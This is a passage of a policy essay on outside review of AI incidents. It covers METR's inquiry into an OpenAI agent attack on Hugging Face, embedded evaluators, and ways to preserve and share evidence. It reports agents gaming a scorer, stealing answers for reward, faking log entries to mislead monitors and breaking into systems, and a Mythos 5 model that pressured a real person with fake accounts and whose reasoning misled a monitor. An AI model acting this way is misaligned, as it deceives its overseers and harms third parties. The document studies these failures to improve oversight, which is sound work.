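Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report included no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown three weeks earlier at Black Hat, a security conference. Hugging Face had included code and evidence from its systems in its own report, which was a few pages shorter. METR's quotations supply some of what OpenAI left out. According to METR's summary of the agents' instructions, they were told to use only one specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else.

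OpenAI was able to check METR's report, but METR had little chance to check OpenAI's. OpenAI read METR's drafts throughout August, commented on them and used the findings in its own analysis. Its scrutiny improved METR's work, for example when the test of the transcripts was repeated on a larger sample. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not help improve it, and confirming the report's contents was out of scope.

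It might have helped, because OpenAI's and METR's accounts conflict in places. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and treated the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal answers. METR concluded that the agents were mainly targeting the scorer. It found that, within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they feared that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

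The conflict over the transcripts is more serious. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR had found faked entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant that no agent had altered an existing log, since METR found no successful case of that either. But an agent can also arrange for a false result to be recorded in the first place, which would mislead a monitor all the same. OpenAI's statement would reassure a reader who did not also have METR's report.

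OpenAI disclosed more about training than its incentives would suggest. It described one agent that broke into the place where a reference answer was stored, copied the answer and was rewarded for doing so. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents more often probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI nevertheless called the incident "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. The attack may well have needed such a combination, but by OpenAI's own measurements, the tendencies behind it had been growing for some time. No outsider has examined the training records to see how far they went.

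OpenAI was less forthcoming about its staff. On-call staff advised after the alert of 27 June that the test could continue, although responders had already worked out that agents were using the software server as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI gave no reason for this advice. Somebody in the company therefore understood a central fact about the incident eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began to take shape, but the leaders who handled the next alarm, on 5 July, did not know the message board existed. An investigator would want to ask the staff who handled the June alert what they had seen, whom they told and what they thought would happen if they stopped the test. METR could not ask them, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

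No one outside OpenAI has tested the repairs either. OpenAI wrote that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests after it knew what the safeguards had to catch, and the next group of agents may behave differently. METR said that the filters on OpenAI's public models would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but noted that it had not investigated this.

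### Permission and compulsion

METR thought the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of misaligned behaviour. This is fair compared with what came before. Outsiders read the raw reasoning of more than a thousand agents while the company was still investigating, and they corrected a common belief about why the attack happened.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI were less satisfied. In a September Guardian article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length, they objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, with clear conditions for opening an investigation and protection for confidential information. Their objection is slightly too broad, because Hugging Face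 had examined its own side of the attack without asking OpenAI, but it is right about everything that happened inside OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena criticised the terms of the inquiry, not METR's work. They relied on METR's finding that the agents wanted to hide their cheating, and they wanted the new body to be able to bring METR in. Their argument also shows how easily a technical finding can change in the retelling. Common Dreams reported that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers, but METR had found that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer and get past security checks, and that they rarely considered deceiving people.

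Some officials had already begun to use their legal powers. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. That order protected evidence in a way that METR's agreement did not. In September, after both reports had come out, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry, according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

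California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November. Its complaint is directly relevant to the topics METR's inquiry left out. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The larger number may include many trivial cases, and the two counts may use different definitions. Still, one question in METR's original post was whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and an answer in August would have been useful.

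OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that the company had been transparent with the attorney general. The state disagrees, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

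If that is accurate, three invited outsiders with no legal powers saw far more of the evidence than a state government with subpoenas. This suggests that the power to compel evidence is not enough on its own, at least until a court enforces it. OpenAI's lawyers had much more reason to be careful with California, because its attorney general could fine the company, while METR could only embarrass it.

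The two kinds of inquiry may also interfere with each other. California's complaint gives the same figures METR had published, about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. A developer deciding whether to invite outsiders after its next incident will know that their report could be used in a lawsuit. It may offer fewer transcripts or insist on broader redactions, and reviewers who depend on its consent will have to decide whether to accept those terms.

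## Reviewers whom the company hires or admits

Instead of relying on its own staff to explain a failure, a company can hire a law or engineering firm to investigate. It can also admit evaluators who work inside the company for weeks or months, sometimes unpaid. The company chooses these outsiders and can usually send them away. Some have still published findings that hurt the company, while in other cases the public got only a summary, so the value of these reviews depends heavily on the terms the reviewers work under.

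### Cruise and its lawyers

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the state's motor vehicle department complained that the company had not told it about the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the whole video.

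Cruise and General Motors hired Quinn Emanuel, an American litigation firm, to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents. In their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, they found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Staff had decided to rely on the video to inform officials. They played it, or tried to, without pointing out what happened after the first stop, and poor internet connections in some meetings probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

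The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But they concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead the regulators.

Exponent, an engineering firm, studied the car separately. It found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a side impact, instead of staying where it was. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise had already recalled all 950 of its cars to correct the software, so this finding did the company little harm. The lawyers' question about what Cruise had told officials was more dangerous for it.

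Government agencies later judged it more harshly. California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500, and the federal road safety agency fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it complied with the terms.

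Quinn Emanuel and the prosecutors had much the same facts and disagreed mainly about intent, the finding that matters most to a client in legal trouble. The disagreement doesn't prove that the firm was biased. Companies sometimes sign admissions to end a case, and the firm wrote only that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, which doesn't clear anyone. But an investigator who wants to stay fair while working for one side would probably produce a report like this one, which states the damaging facts in full but judges them mildly. The facts were still useful because other people could draw their own conclusions from them.

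Cruise also had an unusual reason to publish. It had lost its California permits and needed to regain regulators' trust, which a flattering report would not have helped it do.

### A review that stayed private

OpenAI was under no such pressure when it commissioned its own review. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened.

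OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work.

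Two months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, gave a different account, saying he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, responded by citing WilmerHale's conclusion. Both accounts could be partly true, since a board that thinks it has heard inaccurate things about safety will also lose trust. Readers could settle the matter only by seeing what the witnesses told the lawyers, which OpenAI has not published.

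WilmerHale investigated a boardroom dispute, not an AI incident. But OpenAI could handle an AI incident the same way, by quoting a law firm's conclusion for years without letting anyone check it.

### What happened when the polluter stopped choosing the auditor

Lawyers owe loyalty to their clients, so it is unsurprising if they give those clients the benefit of the doubt. Auditors, however, are supposed to be neutral. The best evidence of how payment affects them comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

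Gujarat already required these plants to have an outside firm measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers left about half of the plants under that system and changed several things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool. It was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
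- Engineers repeated a random sample of the readings soon afterwards, without telling the auditors in advance which ones.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded a limit. The plants also began to pollute less, presumably because they could no longer count on passing.

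Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

This seems to conflict with the company-sale experiment, in which advisers favoured their clients even on a flat fee, probably because the two studies observed different behaviour. The advisers sincerely believed their valuations, whereas an auditor who writes down a figure just under the limit, perhaps without taking a measurement, is knowingly cheating. Pay and rechecking can deter that kind of cheating, but they may do less about an honest investigator who has come to see things from the company's side.

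The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. If the rechecks produced most of the improvement, a reviewer paid by an AI developer could still be reliable as long as someone repeated a sample of the tests. If most of it came from random assignment, rechecks alone would not be enough.

A scheme like Gujarat's would also be harder to run for AI. An engineer can get the right answer by putting a second probe in a chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about why a model attacked a server. Assigning reviewers at random requires a long list of qualified firms, which AI lacks. Developers would also have to pay into the pool, which they have not yet agreed to do. When Anthropic announced a deal with the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it acknowledged that there was no settled system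 for funding independent evaluation.

### Evaluators with a desk inside

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo argued that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which came from a model much earlier in its development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models internally, which someone testing the finished model never sees.

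Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give a team of independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team's tasks would include reporting incidents, so someone other than the company's employees might notice an event and decide that it counted as an incident. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. The six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

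The right to publish was new. METR had needed Anthropic's permission to publish its earlier reviews of the company. One of these, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out five days after the announcement, under terms that METR had agreed to before the new ones existed. It disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it.

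Anthropic cut nothing from the review, even though it was unflattering. The three reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

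Two weeks later METR published more of its work on Anthropic, a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. They estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This time, METR told readers, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

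Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it had the right to remove anything. It removed most of the important evidence from the November review, after it had announced narrower rights. Evaluators with more access see more that the company will not want published, which probably explains the difference. The October reviewers had read only Anthropic's own risk report, while the November team had seen sensitive data on how the company trains its models.

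The word "narrow" may also be misleading. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the estimate, METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This is a useful protection because readers can learn how much they are missing, but they still cannot judge the redacted material for themselves.

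A committee of British MPs tried to get the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White concedes that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off. The reason is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make AI less safe. But the committee could have read the report in confidence, and White does not explain why that would have been too risky.

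It isn't obvious which estimate Anthropic would have preferred, because rapid progress appeals to people buying its shares but worries regulators.

Access to both versions of Anthropic's statement let METR show that the public wording was accurate but conveniently mild, which no outsider could have done alone. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic wrote that passing a factor of two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

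The public still has no outside account of the Claude break-ins. When Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) on 9 September, it had already signed an agreement that was to let METR study them. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no report on these incidents, but it also omits METR's August report on OpenAI, so it isn't conclusive. The review may also be slow rather than blocked. So far, only people who work for Anthropic have published a diagnosis based on the full transcripts.

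Accenture is a less independent choice than METR. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. By Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damning report on a leading model would be awkward for that business.

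### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The agreements give the assessors access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved copies of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September.

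METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. This is a real improvement on the August 2026 inquiry, whose terms kept METR from asking how training had contributed to the attack. OpenAI still has some control over what METR can find, because it chose the run. A smaller run might contain worse behaviour, although the largest is a natural choice.

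Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. They will test whether training rewarded models for working secretly against their developer, and whether anyone would notice if a model did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. This rule is better than an unrestricted right to redact, although the two sides will sometimes disagree about why OpenAI wants a passage removed.

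Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, study what happens inside models, and their results will go mainly to OpenAI's own staff, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and been turned down. This kind of contract work may do more for safety than another public report would, but it shouldn't count as outside scrutiny.

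### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and present only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

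METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through the research organisation RAND, to a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges concedes there is no proof the charity meant the money for METR.

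METR's response to this kind of criticism is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, as a matter of policy. Donations fund it, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million, so it could survive losing any one developer's goodwill. Its criticism of Anthropic's risk report also suggests independence. But the friendships remain, and they can make reviewers more lenient without anyone noticing.

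Gyges put METR's staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. A small team can still find faults. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and discovered several new weaknesses. But if such a small team finds no faults, readers learn little, because it will not have examined most of the company's work.

The objection that a company can revoke reviewers' access is the hardest to answer. If a developer expelled METR, outsiders would notice and draw conclusions, whereas nobody notices an incident that a company never mentions. But a developer can also limit access more quietly, by letting an agreement expire or offering a narrower one next time.

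Bank examiners have much stronger powers. In the United States they can question a bank's officers under oath, and the bank cannot make them leave. Their agencies can fine the bank, stop a practice or remove managers.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the company can remove | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn Emanuel at Cruise | Cruise and General Motors | Cruise and General Motors | The companies | Anything | The companies |
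| WilmerHale at OpenAI | A board committee | OpenAI | The committee | Anything | OpenAI |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random draw | A common pool | The regulator | Nothing | Not the plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free tokens | Both, by agreement | Non-public information | Anthropic |
| METR at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI picks the run, METR the priorities | Confidential information | OpenAI |
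| Resident bank examiners | A government agency | Often banks, through compulsory fees | The agency | Nothing | The agency |

Even with these powers, examiners have grown too close to banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study its supervision of banks. In his 2009 report, Beim wrote that staff deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to speak up. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later said her superiors fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed said it fired her for poor performance, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

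Like bank examiners, METR's team works closely with the company it reviews, but it lacks their powers. Its one advantage is that it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are secret and go to an agency that can act on them. The public that reads METR's reports can't order Anthropic to do anything and often can't see the evidence.

Examiners also work with established accounting rules and capital requirements. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that the science of losing control of AI is too young for talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. METR said of its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight (quoted in *Clarifying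 METR's auditing role*).

### Staff who talk to reviewers

Reviewers also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

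The researchers dispute this. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

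OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that admits reviewers needs rules about what staff give them, and an employee who ignores those rules could make the company less willing to admit reviewers. But an employee who is wrong about the rules can still be right about the danger. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

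The dismissals have that effect whether or not they were fair. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to say less to evaluators. Boeing's representatives had similar worries about reporting pressure, though they at least had a formal duty to the regulator.

Developers could reduce employees' fear of talking to reviewers by writing down what employees may discuss and promising not to punish honest answers. Reviewers could ask to interview employees without a manager present. They could also ask for the right to report publicly if the company later disciplines anyone they interviewed.

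OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does little to encourage employees to talk to Apollo. Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee who tells Apollo something damaging may therefore risk their career without the information ever appearing in the report.

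## Sharing evidence so that others can check a finding

An embedded evaluator can study a developer's records, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's summary. Another remedy is for the developer to investigate its own incident and then share enough evidence for others to test its conclusion. The conflict of interest remains, but a biased finding becomes easier to catch. The developer has to preserve its records, list what exists, give a second party access, publish what it safely can, and let victims and rivals compare its records with their own.

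### What to preserve

Routine deletion can destroy evidence before anyone knows that an incident has happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under some customers' agreements, developers keep nothing. Anthropic discovered the false murder tip after 72 days and the January break-in after about seven months. The records of both incidents survived, but they came from Anthropic's own runs. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, Anthropic could have deleted the evidence after 30 days, before discovering the incident.

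Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period if someone needs to investigate. They would also keep logs longer for riskier work, such as tasks in which an agent can spend a user's money.

The model itself is also evidence, and nobody can re-run it once it has been deleted. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a later investigator might still be able to use it if OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy.

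Ezell and colleagues decide what else to keep by starting from three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent read its situation or chose an action, though the term doesn't imply that it thinks like a person. The PyPI break-in had all three. Anthropic had dropped some alignment training, the test had an open internet connection, contrary to the prompt, and the model misread signs that its surroundings were real. An investigator who looks for each kind of cause is less likely to stop after finding the open connection.

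| Evidence | What the incident report should include | What the developer should keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | All instructions, inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs, with timestamps, for the model and the software around it |
| System details | The exact model and version, and settings needed to repeat the run | Training methods and data, changes between versions, and a secure way to run the same version |
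| Tools | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed | What the agent attempted with each tool, how it got access, what came back and any errors |

Public accounts usually contain much less. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices did not explain why the model had followed those instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* describes the PyPI break-in only briefly. People can use such entries to count incidents, but not to settle a dispute about a cause.

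The incidents of 2026 suggest that this list should also include records from the staff's side, such as alerts, messages and decisions to continue a run. No one can tell from the agents' logs alone why OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test continue.

Next, the developer needs an inventory of every relevant run, with its date, model, test and any known gaps. It should finalize the list before the analysis starts. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether a record never existed or the investigators left it out. In July, Anthropic searched the runs that its staff believed could have reached the internet, but they were wrong about one set, so the search left it out. An outsider with a full list of Irregular's tests might have asked why that set was missing.

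The developer could also give an outsider a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone changes them. A hash cannot show that a record was accurate when it was hashed, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had altered some of their records.

### A second party with its own records

The best example of shared evidence so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it.

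The institute had the transcripts because it had run the test on Anthropic's model. The two organizations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. They discussed their findings but published separate analyses. The institute also arranged to share the transcripts with METR.

Anthropic had a reason to blame the test, while the institute, because it had deliberately connected the test to the internet, had a reason to blame the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the institute's findings, which support what Anthropic had concluded in September about its own incidents. This is stronger support than Irregular's agreement with Anthropic about the network fault, because that agreement was not independent.

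The institute's researchers restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, and simulated everything that followed. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. When the researchers instead gave it the same information and asked about the attack, it usually said the attack would harm a real person.

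XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and the institute differ on why newer models behave better. In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had suggested in September that better training explained the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and they lacked the training records that might have helped settle this. The institute could therefore check how the models behaved, but could not check Anthropic's explanation, which is the one that best suits its business.

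Competing developers and the victims could also compare records. Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the company database it broke into, and Anthropic suspects that other AI models had left them. Irregular has confirmed that a few of its customers' models attacked the same site. If those developers and the victim matched their logs, they could work out which model did what, and each developer would find it harder to understate its own part.

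### The Mythos 5 transcript

In September, Anthropic published the full transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, so that others could build on the company's analysis. To its credit, Anthropic chose the run that worried it most. But Claude broke into outside systems in seven runs, and readers have the transcript of only one.

The transcript shows the model getting onto the internet at action 30 and committing to its plan before action 70. At action 81 it notes that PyPI's defences resemble those of the real internet, and one action later it talks itself out of the idea. Readers can check whether Anthropic quoted these passages fairly and whether it left out similar ones, but they need more than the transcript to check other claims.

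| Anthropic's claim | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| The model clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. | The transcript |
| Copies of the model recognised such signs in 79% of the same outputs. | The transcript and Mythos 5 |
| Stronger signs did not change how often it went ahead. | Mythos 5 without its safeguards, and the edited transcripts |
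| In 44 of 234 actions where it called its surroundings simulated, its internal activity suggested they were real. | The model's weights and Anthropic's tools for interpreting them |
| Dropping some alignment training probably made the model worse. | Training records and both versions of the model |
| All 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security firms scanning for threats. | The firms' own records |

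An ordinary customer could not repeat the experiments. When Anthropic tested the hacking filters from three of its newer models on the transcripts, all of them were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), before the model in the transcripts had done anything wrong. Outside researchers would need Anthropic's permission to work without such filters.

Even the 1% figure involves judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as clear recognition. Anthropic could not check all of its AI graders' answers by hand, and has more confidence in comparisons between experiments than in any single percentage. Other researchers could reclassify all 1,881 actions with a different company's model and read the passages where the two classifications differ.

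By early December 2026, no outside group appeared to have published such a reanalysis or independently confirmed the finding. Lemieux and Abouzeid discuss the incident but cite Anthropic's assessment for what happened. Publishing the transcript gave the public a chance to check the finding, and it may have made Anthropic's staff more careful about what they claimed.

### When the developer's model reads the evidence

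Most of the evidence from these incidents is too long for people to read. METR's 1,300 or so transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, and Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. Both METR and Anthropic relied on AI from the company under investigation to read them.

METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made errors that METR took some time to catch, including making up differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol to review the episode, and that copy suggested that the summary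 might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change.

METR thought a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but it could not have completed the work in the time available without AI.

Anthropic's search raises a similar problem. Claude reviewed the transcripts that a first scan had flagged, but Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled another Claude-based monitor. A reviewer with the same weakness could miss another incident. An outsider who uses the developer's model to read the evidence therefore still depends on the developer, even if the developer has handed over every file.

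The UK institute did not fully avoid this dependence. It ran its simulated tests with a version of Petri, Anthropic's publicly released testing tool, and used Claude Opus 5, one of the eight models under test, to conduct them. In 89% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its score hard to compare with the others. Repeating the tests with another company's model conducting them would help show whether using Opus 5 affected the scores.

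People can check a random sample of the AI's work, as METR did when it traced 100 messages to find out how many agents were missing from its data. This works well for common errors but poorly for rare incidents. If people read 3,000 random transcripts that Anthropic's search had cleared and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the cleared transcripts contained an incident. Among 481 million transcripts, hundreds of thousands could still contain one.

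A second company's model is more useful for rare incidents because it can read everything the first one read. If each model misses 10% of incidents and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. But if the same reasoning misleads both models, both still miss almost 10%. This is plausible because Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI gave invalid reasons for believing that a real person was simulated. Reviewers can reduce this risk by hiding the agent's reasoning from the model that judges its actions, which made Anthropic's monitor far more likely to flag what Mythos 5 did.

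Investigators can also test their search on cases they already understand. Anthropic's wider search found all four known break-ins again, which is reassuring. An outsider could make the test harder by planting altered transcripts of those break-ins, with different details and more persuasive reasoning, without telling the people who run the search.

A developer may be unwilling to send the evidence to a rival's model, because the rival would receive the developer's confidential data. The developer could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own premises, though that model might be worse at analyzing the evidence. Hugging Face used such a model to investigate the attack on its own systems.

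### What sharing costs

Some transcripts contain other people's private information. Opus 4.7 found records of 433 users in the company database it broke into, and removing names might not be enough to hide who they were. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing redacted logs and saving the complete ones for investigators. Publishing a raw chain of thought may also help rivals copy a model, which is a reason to show it only to a few reviewers under contract.

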